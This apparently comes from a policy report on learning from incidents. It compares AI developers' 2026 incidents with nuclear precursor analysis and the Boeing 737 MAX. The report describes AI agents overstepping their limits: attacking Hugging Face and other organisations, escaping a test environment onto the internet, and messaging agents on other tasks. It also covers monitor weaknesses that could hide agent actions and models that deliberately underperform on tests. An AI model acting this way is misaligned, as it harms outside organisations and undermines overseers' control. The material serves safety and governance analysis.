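| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | Monitors on advanced training and tests; new test for attacks outside the task | Training paused in August |
| Claude models attack three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | More monitoring of tests and checks on partners planned | Cyber tests stopped on 23 July |
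| OpenAI agents access Medicare portal | June | By August | To the government in September | No separate change known | No separate change known |
| OpenAI research model gets online | 20 September | September | By 25 September | Internet access barred; AI agents test the barriers | Training paused until 1 October |

OpenAI and Anthropic made their largest changes within weeks of discovering the break-ins, so the evidence affected their decisions once they recognised an incident. The longest delays came earlier, between an event and someone recognising what it meant. The September response was faster, but the escape shows that the first repairs had not closed every route.

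The clearest effect on a release came from internal tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in those tests. The same kind of fault had led agents to Hugging Face, and this time OpenAI acted before the public had the model.

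On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number comes from a broad search of past activity, so it does not mean such incidents had become more common.

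### Safety cases for training

In September, OpenAI also proposed using safety cases for training. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough under stated conditions. Developers discuss them more often for releases, but the summer's incidents show why a training run may need one.

A safety case for the research model might have claimed that its agents could not reach the internet, could not communicate with agents on other tasks, and would be shut down promptly if they tried. The events of late May contradicted the first two claims, and the decision of 27 June contradicted the third. If someone had written these claims down, staff who saw an unexpected message between agents would have known that it undermined the reasons for letting the run continue. The EU Code similarly requires companies to state the conditions under which their justification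 for a release would fail.

However, a safety case is unreliable if its assumptions are wrong. Anyone writing one in April would probably have trusted the package service, as OpenAI's engineers did. The company would also have to decide who can reject a safety case. If the team that needs the training run also approves its safety case, the process may delay the run without making it safer.

### Monitoring that starts too late

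The EU Code's post-market monitoring does not cover a model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never offered that model to users. A company could fully comply with this part of the Code without monitoring the model during its most dangerous use. The Code's lighter tests during development help a little, but they measure what a model can do at certain moments, so they cannot replace monitoring what its agents are doing.

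OpenAI now requires its monitors to run during all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, it requires them whenever the model uses tools, including when staff are using it. Basing the requirement on capability makes more sense than basing it on release, because an agent can break into a hospital's network even if it hasn't been released.

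### Did EU law require a report?

The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covered these. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase normally refers to a planned trial, and there was no plan to run one on Hugging Face.

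Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required OpenAI's report. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol strengthens the case for a duty to report because it was already on the market, although the tested agents ran with fewer safeguards. OpenAI could have relied on the exemption more easily if the research model had acted alone. It would be odd for the duty to depend on Sol's involvement, since Sol did less of the damage than the research model.

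Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who gives a broader reading. According to the official, the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. No court has yet confirmed this reading, which would prevent a company from avoiding responsibility by calling an attack a test.

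If the rules did apply, the Code would have allowed five days for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July, so its five days would have ended on 29 July. The Indian Express reported that both companies briefed the Commission before going public. Anthropic went public on 30 July, so this does not establish whether it met the deadline. It also does not establish whether an informal briefing would count as a report.

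The AI Office has asked both companies, among other things, how they revised their risk assessments after the incidents. The answers could reveal more than the public reports, which give no estimate of how likely another escape is.

Even on the official's reading, the Act would apply only after a model had escaped and affected the EU market. So OpenAI would probably not have had to report the May messages or the 27 June alert to the AI Office, though both came when the attack could still have been prevented.

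## Nuclear power: updating risk estimates from near-accidents

US nuclear plant operators must report many equipment failures and unplanned shutdowns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), even if nothing worse follows. Since 1979, the NRC has used these reports to estimate how close each event came to *core damage*, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and may melt. It calls the events that came close enough *precursors*, and finds and analyses them through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Core damage is so rare that the NRC can learn little about the current risk from counting cases, but precursors occur several times a year.

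### From Three Mile Island to the first estimates

The programme needs a risk model in which to place each event. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first such model for commercial reactors. It combined event trees with *fault trees*, which trace a system's failure back to its possible causes. In 1978 the Lewis Committee, a review group, recommended that analysts study real events in the same way.

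In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open, but the industry missed the warning. In March 1979, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and further equipment failures and human errors led to core damage. An inquiry by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that the agency and the industry had to evaluate operating experience systematically. The NRC set up its accident precursor programme in the summer of 1979 (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

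For the first report, published in 1982, analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. They estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year). After comments on the report, the contractor, Science Applications, Inc., had a separate in-house team check the findings. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was much lower, at 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years. Sattison attributes the drop to more reliable systems, additional protection and fewer failures that set off others.

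### Placing a real event in the model

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure. Staff at the Idaho National Laboratory first screen out about 85% of the event reports. An NRC analyst examines the rest. If an event needs a detailed analysis, the analyst changes the computer model of the affected plant to match what happened. Equipment that failed in the event also fails in the model, while everything else keeps its usual chance of failing. The model then gives the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that core damage would follow, given what had already gone wrong.

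Suppose a plant loses its main feedwater, the system that carries heat away from the reactor. The backup pumps start, and nobody outside the plant notices. The analyst estimates what could have happened instead. With invented figures, the backup fails with a probability of 0.02, and the operators then fail to restore cooling in time with a probability of 0.05:

P(core damage, given the loss of feedwater) = 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

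About one in a thousand such events would end in core damage. That chance depends on the plant's condition that day, but not on how rarely plants lose feedwater, because the loss has already occurred. If mechanics had taken one backup pump apart, the chance that the backup fails might be 0.2, and the chance of core damage would be ten times higher.

Some precursors are faults that nobody noticed because the plant never needed the broken equipment. For these, analysts calculate how much the fault increased the probability of core damage while it lasted. Suppose one of a plant's two emergency generators was broken for three months, and the plant had a 1% chance of losing outside power in that time. A working generator has a 2% chance of failing, and the operators have a 5% chance of failing to recover.

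With one generator broken: 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00001

With both in working order: 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0000002

The fault added about 1 in 100,000 to the risk, assuming that the generators fail independently. If a badly made part disabled the first generator, the second may contain the same part, and the true increase would be larger. The NRC uses its plant models to estimate the risk from an event, and it uses the resulting precursor analyses to improve how the models handle such shared causes and the operators' chances of recovery.

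The programme page, NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, gives these thresholds for either measure.

| Category | Lowest probability |
|---|---|
| Precursor | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Important precursor | 1 in 10,000 |
| Significant precursor | 1 in 1,000 |

The invented loss of feedwater would barely qualify as significant. For events that shut a reactor down or otherwise require its safety systems, the lowest threshold can be higher, so that analysts don't spend time on routine shutdowns. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant led to an automatic shutdown. Analysts put the probability of core damage at 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so they did not count the event.

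### Davis-Besse in 2002

The NRC's list of significant precursors, last revised in July 2024, has 57 entries, only four of them from after 1990. The most recent is again from Davis-Besse. In February 2002, cracked nozzles on the lid of the reactor vessel were leaking, and the lid itself had deteriorated. The plant also had two other faults. Debris could have clogged the sump from which pumps draw water after a leak, and the high-pressure pumps might have deteriorated while recirculating that water. Analysts estimated that together these problems raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000.

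Much of the concern came from the combination of faults, because the damaged lid made a serious leak more likely and the other faults would have made it harder to cool the reactor after one. The NRC's inspection process normally rates each of an operator's failings separately, so it could underestimate the danger of faults that occur together. The precursor programme covers everything that was wrong at the same time, whoever was to blame.

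The list also allows a rough check of the method. The probabilities for the events from 1969 to 1979 add up to about 1.0, so we would expect about one case of core damage if they all happened again. The country had one in those years, at Three Mile Island, which the list omits because it was an actual accident. The probabilities for the events since 1980 add up to about 0.06, and there has been no core damage. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence. No accidents or two would also have been unsurprising in the first period, and analysts made these estimates after learning from Three Mile Island what to look for.

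### Updating how often something fails

The conditional probability describes one event. To estimate the risk in a normal year, analysts also need to know how often such events occur, and each new case also helps them estimate that frequency.

Suppose plants have lost feedwater in this way twice in 1,000 reactor-years, a rate of 0.002 a year. Over the next 500 reactor-years, it happens three more times. The new data alone suggest a rate of 0.006, but three cases could be bad luck. *Gamma-Poisson updating* combines the old and new evidence. It is a form of Bayes' theorem for events that occur at random at a steady rate, with a Poisson distribution for the number of events and a gamma distribution for the uncertainty about the rate. If the prior evidence is worth *a* failures in *b* years, and analysts then observe *k* failures in *t* years, the new estimate is

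rate = (a + k) / (b + t) = (2 + 3) / (1,000 + 500) ≈ 0.0033 a year

If each loss of feedwater has a 0.001 chance of leading to core damage, the yearly risk from this path rises from 2 in a million to 3.3 in a million.

How much the estimate changes depends on how much evidence supported the old one. If the old rate of 0.002 had come from 20 failures in 10,000 reactor-years, the same three failures would have raised it only to about 0.0022. The prior evidence can also be expert judgement, which analysts treat as equivalent to a certain number of reactor-years. Analysts who are overconfident in the old estimate will then learn too little from new failures, even if their arithmetic is correct.

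### What the trend data show

According to the NRC, both precursors overall and the more serious ones became significantly less frequent between 1969 and 2023. In a 1998 paper, the NRC reported that 1997 was the first year without a precursor above 1 in 10,000, after an average of five a year over the previous decade.

Part of the change may come from how analysts counted. Until 1992 they used simplified calculations that may have exaggerated some risks, which would make the early years look too dangerous. In the 1970s and 1980s, they also usually excluded failures that left a working backup. Later experience showed that some of these exceed the threshold, so leaving them out would make those years look too safe. Sattison concludes that, with so many changes in methods, nobody should infer overall risk trends from the programme's reports. The NRC is more confident that plants have become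 safer, but says the precursor data should be only one input to that conclusion. The fall from dozens of significant precursors in the 1970s to one since 2000 is probably too large for changes in method alone to explain.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period of the programme, with no significant trend within the decade. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the others, so a count of precursors is a poor measure of danger.

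Emergency generator failures produced 16 precursors in the last three of those years, matching the record set from 1990 to 1992. The NRC notes that this increase is not statistically significant, and it regards the absence of significant increases in any group as a sign that its oversight works. The data don't fully support that conclusion, because with seven or eight precursors a year, a statistical test could easily miss a moderate rise.

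### From precursors to inspections

Several parts of the NRC use these estimates. The agency includes significant precursors in its annual reports to Congress, and staff have searched the data for adverse trends across the industry, according to an NRC status report. The plant operator has 30 days to challenge a draft analysis. The NRC then publishes the final version and sends it to the operator for use in the operator's own programme of learning from experience.

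Inspectors rate the failings they find on a scale from green to red, with boundaries at 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The precursor programme uses these ratings where they cover the whole event, which avoids doing the work twice. After a serious event, other staff make a first estimate within several days to decide how large an inspection is needed. The precursor analysts take longer and can wait for the engineering results. In 1998 the Commission ordered that this work remain independent of licensing, so the people who judge an event are not those who licensed the plant.

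The programme has sometimes been slow to analyse events. Analysts skipped those of 1982 and 1983 to catch up with recent ones, and returned to them only between 1994 and 1997. The skipped events included two failures, three days apart, of the automatic reactor shutdown system at the Salem plant in New Jersey. The programme now works much faster. The NRC published its report on 2024 in April 2025 and its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June 2026.

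Good results can also lead to less inspection. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the NRC reviewed precursors and other records before it revised its basic inspection programme. The agency had already cut inspection hours in 2025 by telling inspectors to check the minimum number of samples. The NRC says its changes match oversight to the industry's actual safety performance.

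The NRC can reasonably put less effort into safer plants, but it needs inspections to find precursors. Plants don't usually have to report the failure of one piece of equipment if a backup remains, so analysts rely partly on inspection reports to learn of such cases. One of the ten precursors of 2024, a generator failure at Waterford, was identified from an inspection finding, and the plant had filed no event report. If inspectors check less, the number of precursors found could fall even if safety doesn't improve.

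### Events that the models leave out

The highest estimate on the list is for a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where the NRC puts the conditional probability of core damage at 0.4. An engineer using a candle to look for air leaks started the fire, which destroyed cables and disabled all the emergency cooling systems of one reactor. Yet in 2024 most of the NRC's plant models still omitted fires inside the plant, floods inside the plant, or both. Analysts have to estimate those risks separately, often only in words.

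In the programme's early decades, many events did not fit the models. For 1990, analysts identified 28 precursors and another 53 events that might have been important but were impractical to analyse or lacked enough information. By 1997 there were no such events. Sattison argues that when analysts can't place a noteworthy event in a model, the model may be inadequate. A list of these events can therefore show where to extend the model, even if it includes no probabilities.

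A real event also corrects only the part of the risk model it involves. If analysts set a pump to "failed" but still underestimate how often operators make mistakes, the conditional probability of an accident will be too low. In a report on plant risk studies, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected that analysts assumed reactor vessels could not fail, ignored damage from ageing and expected workers to make fewer mistakes than they do. The damaged vessel lid at Davis-Besse shows why the first two assumptions matter.

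The accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011 is the hardest case for the method. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded emergency generators. Three reactors melted down. Systems that were supposed to back each other up failed together, and multiplying their separate chances of failure would have made this seem almost impossible. Suppose two generators each fail with a probability of 0.02 when a plant loses outside power. If they are independent, both fail in 0.04% of cases. But if one power loss in a hundred comes with a flood that disables both, the figure is

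0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.0104

or about 1%, which is 26 times higher. Analysts can include floods in a risk model, so Fukushima does not refute the mathematics. It shows how wrong a result can be when they leave out one shared cause.

Precursors do little to prevent this error because rare natural disasters leave few near-accidents to study. Natural events, mostly hurricanes and high winds, caused only five of the 74 US precursors from 2015 to 2024. The programme also covers only events in the United States, so its data exclude Fukushima. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all its plant models in December 2017, more than six years after the Fukushima accident, and added high winds in 2020.

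### What AI developers could adopt

Touzet and colleagues, who compare AI with nuclear power and four other fields, think the basic method also applies to AI, including Bayesian updates after each evaluation or incident. The near misses at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 would be natural candidates for such an analysis.

The nuclear programme also began with crude models. Its first analysts used one standard set of event trees for each of the two main reactor types and considered only four kinds of initial failure. For the events of 1994, analysts had 75 models of individual plants. AI developers could start without a complete risk model, although their first estimates would deserve little trust.

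However, Touzet and colleagues point out serious differences between reactors and AI models. Engineers design a reactor from parts whose functions they understand, whereas developers train an AI model and cannot fully explain how it works. An AI model has no component comparable to a pump with a known failure rate. AI models also serve so many purposes that nobody can list all the paths to harm, and some models may deliberately perform badly in tests.

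Rapid change also makes updated rates less reliable. The formula above gives a reactor-year from long ago the same weight as a recent one, which is acceptable if the equipment has hardly changed. A developer that replaces its model every few months would have to give the old evidence less weight, and would have to guess how much less. If it treated data from the previous model as only a tenth as relevant, the 2 failures in 1,000 years would count as 0.2 in 100, and the new estimate would be 3.2 / 600, or about 0.0053 instead of 0.0033.

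Besides relying on probabilities, nuclear regulators require a plant to withstand certain severe accidents, however unlikely, such as a broken coolant pipe combined with the worst single failure of a safety system. The plant either passes or fails. Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees for the gravest AI risks but acknowledge that current models are too opaque for strong ones. They call for research on AI systems that developers can prove are safe. Until that research succeeds, AI risk estimates will lack the safeguard that nuclear estimates have.

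The programme also offers no precedent for deliberate misuse, such as a gang attacking a hospital, because it excludes security events. Its closest match in AI is an accident, such as an agent escaping from a test.

The NRC's rules for collecting evidence may be more useful to AI regulators than its formulas. Nuclear plants are legally required to report events in a standard format, and NRC inspectors permanently on site would notice a missing report. Sattison describes compliance as almost complete. He says that any precursor programme must overcome two obstacles to honest reporting, commercial secrecy and fear of the consequences, and AI companies face both. Under the EU Code, they can keep many near misses to themselves, so a fault that one company discovers may remain unknown to the others. A regulator could require reports of near misses now, even though the risk models needed to analyse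 them are still crude.

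## The Boeing 737 MAX: a risk estimate that did not stop the flights

US aviation has a safety system much like the nuclear one. Aircraft makers analyse how each system could fail and test important failures in simulators. Once an aircraft is in service, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses data from flights to estimate the risk of an accident. Boeing and the FAA did all of this for the 737 MAX, yet two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Between the crashes, the FAA estimated that the fault behind the first crash could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet, and it let the aircraft keep flying.

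### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX is an updated version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than its predecessor's, and Boeing found during development that they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a steep angle to the oncoming air. If this *angle of attack* becomes too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s.

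The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the US, examined how Boeing had assessed this software. Its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), explains that MCAS worked only when pilots were flying manually with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again. Because MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, a faulty sensor could make it lower the nose repeatedly in an aircraft that was flying normally.

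Boeing's engineers had considered unwanted MCAS activation in a *hazard assessment*, in which engineers classify each possible failure by its effects as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how much protection the system needs. Boeing classed unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it should rarely happen and might make the aircraft harder to control or increase the crew's workload.

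Boeing put another MCAS failure in the stricter "hazardous" class, with a limit of 1 in 10 million. The FAA later asked a team of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign regulators to review the certification. In Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the team describes how Boeing met this limit. It multiplied the chance of the failure by 1 in 1,000, its figure for how likely the aircraft was to be in certain flight conditions:

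0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001

The failure could therefore be as likely as 1 in 10,000 and still meet the limit. The team objected that the figure of 1 in 1,000 came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this purpose.

### Four seconds to respond

The "major" rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and correct it immediately without exceptional skill. Boeing also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow the "runaway stabiliser" procedure, which includes switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its aircraft.

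The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the timing to FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second to recognise a fault and three seconds to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome without difficulty. In ten seconds, it would move more than twice as far.

The review team found no studies that supported the four seconds. The guidance was for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The three-second reaction time dates back to the 1960s, when crews constantly watched the autopilot. NASA had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. However, manufacturers had to justify their recognition time only if it was less than one second, so they did not have to justify the usual assumption.

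Boeing also had its own contrary evidence. In late 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents. The company could find no record of having told the FAA.

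Michael Teal, the aircraft's former chief project engineer, told the committee that he had not known of the test until he prepared for his interview in 2020. He said he had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. But the test had shown that a professional test pilot could intervene too late. That was a good reason to repeat the test with more pilots, although one slow response is not enough to estimate how often airline crews would fail.

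### A simulator test without the alarms

Boeing tested how pilots would respond, but the NTSB found that its engineers had moved the simulated stabiliser directly instead of giving MCAS a false sensor reading. A false reading also sets off other warnings, so the pilots faced a simpler problem than a real sensor fault would have given them.

| What the pilots noticed | Simulator test | Accident flights |
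|---|---|---|
| Trim wheel turning, heavier controls, nose dropping | Yes | Yes |
| Control column shaking to warn of a stall | No | Yes |
| Warnings that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed | No | Yes |

Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to study how pilots respond to unwanted MCAS activation regardless of the cause. This simplification is reasonable only if pilots respond the same way whatever the cause, and the test could not show whether they did. The test also carried over the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser, which should have been checked.

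An AI developer could make the same mistake. Suppose it assumes in its risk model that staff will stop a misbehaving agent within a minute of an alert. Staff will probably pass a test with one obvious alert on a quiet afternoon, but the developer still won't know what they would do at night if the agent's actions set off a hundred alerts in different systems. A better test would have an agent misbehave in a copy of those systems and send staff all the resulting alerts.

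The first crew known to have faced the full set of warnings was flying the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before it crashed. They countered several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the stabiliser motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again and the pilots adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings and a third warning light.

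After this near miss, the aircraft left on its next flight with the same fault. On 29 October 2018, a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes. They did not fully correct the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt later said that neither accident crew had reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed.

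### A design change that did not reopen the analysis

Boeing had also changed MCAS after assessing its safety. The original version was designed for high speeds, but in March 2016 the company decided to extend it to low speeds because flight tests had shown unacceptable behaviour near a stall. The safety assessment covered Revision C of the software requirements. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C.

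The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator after the change, and that the hazard's class stayed the same. Both accounts can be true if Boeing repeated the simulator check without updating the written analysis. But repeating the check could not make up for the missing alarms, and the NTSB found that none of Boeing's simulator tests had examined the alarms' combined effect.

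Boeing had reasons for not revising the analysis. It considered high speed the critical case, so it saw no need to reassess MCAS for low speeds. It also assumed the crew would undo each movement before the next, so it considered repeated activations no worse than one.

Boeing had analysed only the worst combination of sensor faults, in which one sensor fails and the other gives a false reading. That combination was catastrophic, but Boeing judged it extremely improbable. It did not separately analyse a false reading from a single sensor, the fault involved in both crashes. A less severe fault can carry more risk than the worst case if it is much more likely, so analysing only the worst case is not enough.

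The EU Code requires a new look at the risks when an AI model changes materially, but such a rule might not have helped here. Boeing considered whether to reopen its analysis and decided that the change did not require it. The engineers who decided this relied on the same assumptions about pilots as the original analysis. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing kept these assumptions in separate documents, with "no obvious feedback loop" to check that they remained valid.

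It was hard for the FAA to notice. Boeing did not update some certification documents to describe MCAS's low-speed function, and it spread the description of MCAS across several others. The FAA also delegated approval of MCAS safety documents to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The part of Boeing that did this work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had 45.

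At about the time of the extension, Boeing removed MCAS from the draft manual for pilots. The FAA board that decided what training pilots needed therefore did not fully understand MCAS.

In December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that it had not violated any process in developing MCAS. After its own review, the FAA reached the same conclusion in early 2019. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure objected that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months, the rules were flawed. The objection is fair, although the committee also blamed Boeing and the FAA for how they worked within those rules.

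### About 15 crashes

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA warned in an emergency directive that a false sensor reading could lead to repeated nose-down movements, and told pilots to switch off the stabiliser motor and leave it off. According to FlightGlobal, the directive did not mention MCAS.

On 3 December, FAA staff estimated what would happen if the directive stayed in force but Boeing never fixed MCAS. They assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, a lifetime of about 30 years, and one crew in 100 failing to respond properly. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), they assumed the other 99 would react successfully within ten seconds. They projected slightly more than 15 crashes and over 2,900 deaths.

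The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. We can get a rough idea of the risk until then by assuming that every aircraft flies for 30 years and always faces the same risk:

4,800 × 30 = 144,000 aircraft-years

144,000 / 15 = 9,600 aircraft-years per crash

By March 2019, airlines had 387 of the aircraft. Over seven months, a fleet of that size would fly for about 226 aircraft-years:

226 / 9,600 ≈ 0.024 crashes

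This means about a 2.4% chance of another crash before the fix. An official who saw this figure might have been less alarmed than one who saw "15 crashes", although both describe the same risk.

Both figures depend on the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail. If one in ten failed, the same calculation would give 150 crashes over the life of the fleet and about a 21% chance of one before July. There was already reason to doubt the lower failure rate. The fault had occurred on two flights of the Lion Air aircraft, and the second had crashed. If 99% of crews could cope, the chance of at least one crash in two such flights would be

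1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%

Neither crew had seen the directive, so the FAA could expect later crews to do better, but it needed evidence that the directive would make such a large difference. The Joint Authorities Technical Review cites an earlier case in which a crew did not follow new instructions. After a Helios Airways crash in 2005, the FAA required crews to put on oxygen masks whenever they heard the altitude warning. One of its inspectors later watched a US airline crew hear the warning and leave their masks off.

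### Why the aircraft kept flying

An FAA review board in Seattle considered the estimate on 11 December. According to Boeing, the board thought the directive and Boeing's own bulletin to pilots would be enough until the company changed the software. In the five months between the crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft.

Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the second crash, told CNBC that staff had made the estimate to help decide how quickly to require a fix, FlightGlobal reports. But the estimate came with no commitment to ground the aircraft if the result was bad enough.

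The FAA normally compares the estimated risk before a repair with a guideline for acceptable risk. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review suggested that, after a fatal crash, the guideline should be lowered to between 10% and 25% of its normal level. If the guideline normally allowed a 4% chance of another crash before the repair, the lowered one would allow between 0.4% and 1%, and an estimate of 2.4% would exceed it. A guideline like this would have required officials to ground the aircraft or explain why they had not.

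Dickson defended the decision at a hearing in December 2019. Aerospace America reports that the agency had believed the emergency directive would be enough. Dickson told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. He later wrote that the agency had known a faulty sensor led MCAS to push the nose down, and had decided in November 2018 to require a redesign. Indonesian investigators took a year to fully explain the crash, but the FAA already knew enough to decide whether the aircraft should fly.

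Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's top safety official, told the committee that the agency had decided the redesign could wait because pilots were part of the system. He was not familiar with the details of the estimate. The FAA would not tell the committee which senior officials had known about the estimate, so we cannot tell whether they considered it and accepted the risk or never saw it.

Boeing said its analysis was consistent with the FAA's and that both had followed the established process. That agreement would be little reassurance if both analyses assumed that nearly all crews would respond correctly.

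On 10 March 2019, the pilots of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX faced the same fault. The NTSB reports that they discussed the switches for the stabiliser motor and that flight data suggest they then turned it off. By then MCAS had pushed the nose down so far that they had to keep pulling on the controls. They could adjust the stabiliser with a hand wheel, but the wheel becomes harder to turn as speed increases. Shortly before the crash, the motor seems to have been on again, and MCAS moved the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

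The FAA completed another analysis on 12 March and grounded the aircraft the next day, 100 days after it had estimated 15 crashes.

### What changed afterwards

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once each time they show too steep an angle. These changes address the first two safety issues in the review by FAA (2021), which were reliance on one sensor and repeated commands. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020 and required new pilot training.

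A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires the FAA to review and validate the underlying assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates certain decisions about critical design features to a manufacturer. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. In 2024, the FAA updated its main rule on system safety assessments, after the international reviewers had complained that the agency was still using outdated guidance despite recommendations from 2001.

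A National Academies panel also reviewed the method behind the December 2018 estimate. FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems* lists insufficient staff training and expertise among the weaknesses the panel found. The panel made 13 recommendations, but the FAA declined to discuss the 2018 estimate with it, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. That made it harder for the panel to find out why an estimate of 15 crashes had not led the FAA to ground the aircraft. The 2020 Act sets no level of estimated risk at which the FAA must ground an aircraft.

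## What separates a working loop from a paper exercise

For each of the eight cases, we can ask whether new evidence changed a test, an estimate or a decision, and how long the change took. When the evidence is unwelcome, it also matters who could overrule whom. In the table, we follow one piece of evidence from each case.

| Case | Evidence | What changed | Time taken | Who could overrule whom |
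|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose break-ins, July 2026 | Commission requests information; changes to Model Reports not public | About a month | Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model |
| Google DeepMind | Models solve most of the hacking challenges | Test: 13 harder challenges | Within 8 months of the first results | Not public who could stop a release against executives' wishes |
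| SaferAI | Human experts expect more damage than simulated ones | No revised estimate known | Not known | SaferAI has no say over releases |
| ChatGPT | Users encounter a flattering model, April 2025 | Decision: OpenAI restores the old version. Test: it promises sycophancy tests | 4 days; 8 days | OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers |
| Anthropic | Company finds that Claude models broke into three organisations | Estimate: risk rises from "very low" to "low" | 3 weeks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide; board approval needed in only one situation |
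| 2026 incidents | OpenAI staff notice agents online, about 26 May | Decision: OpenAI stops using the research model | 2 months | On-call staff advised continuing in June; not public who could have overruled them |
| Nuclear power | Equipment failures and shutdowns in 2024 | Estimate: NRC counts ten precursors | 4 to 16 months | NRC decides after hearing the operator |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Lion Air crash, October 2018 | Estimate: about 15 more crashes. Decision: FAA grounds the fleet after a second crash | 35 days; 135 days | FAA could ground the fleet; not public which officials saw the estimate |

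The last column is the hardest to fill in. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risks. The index also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

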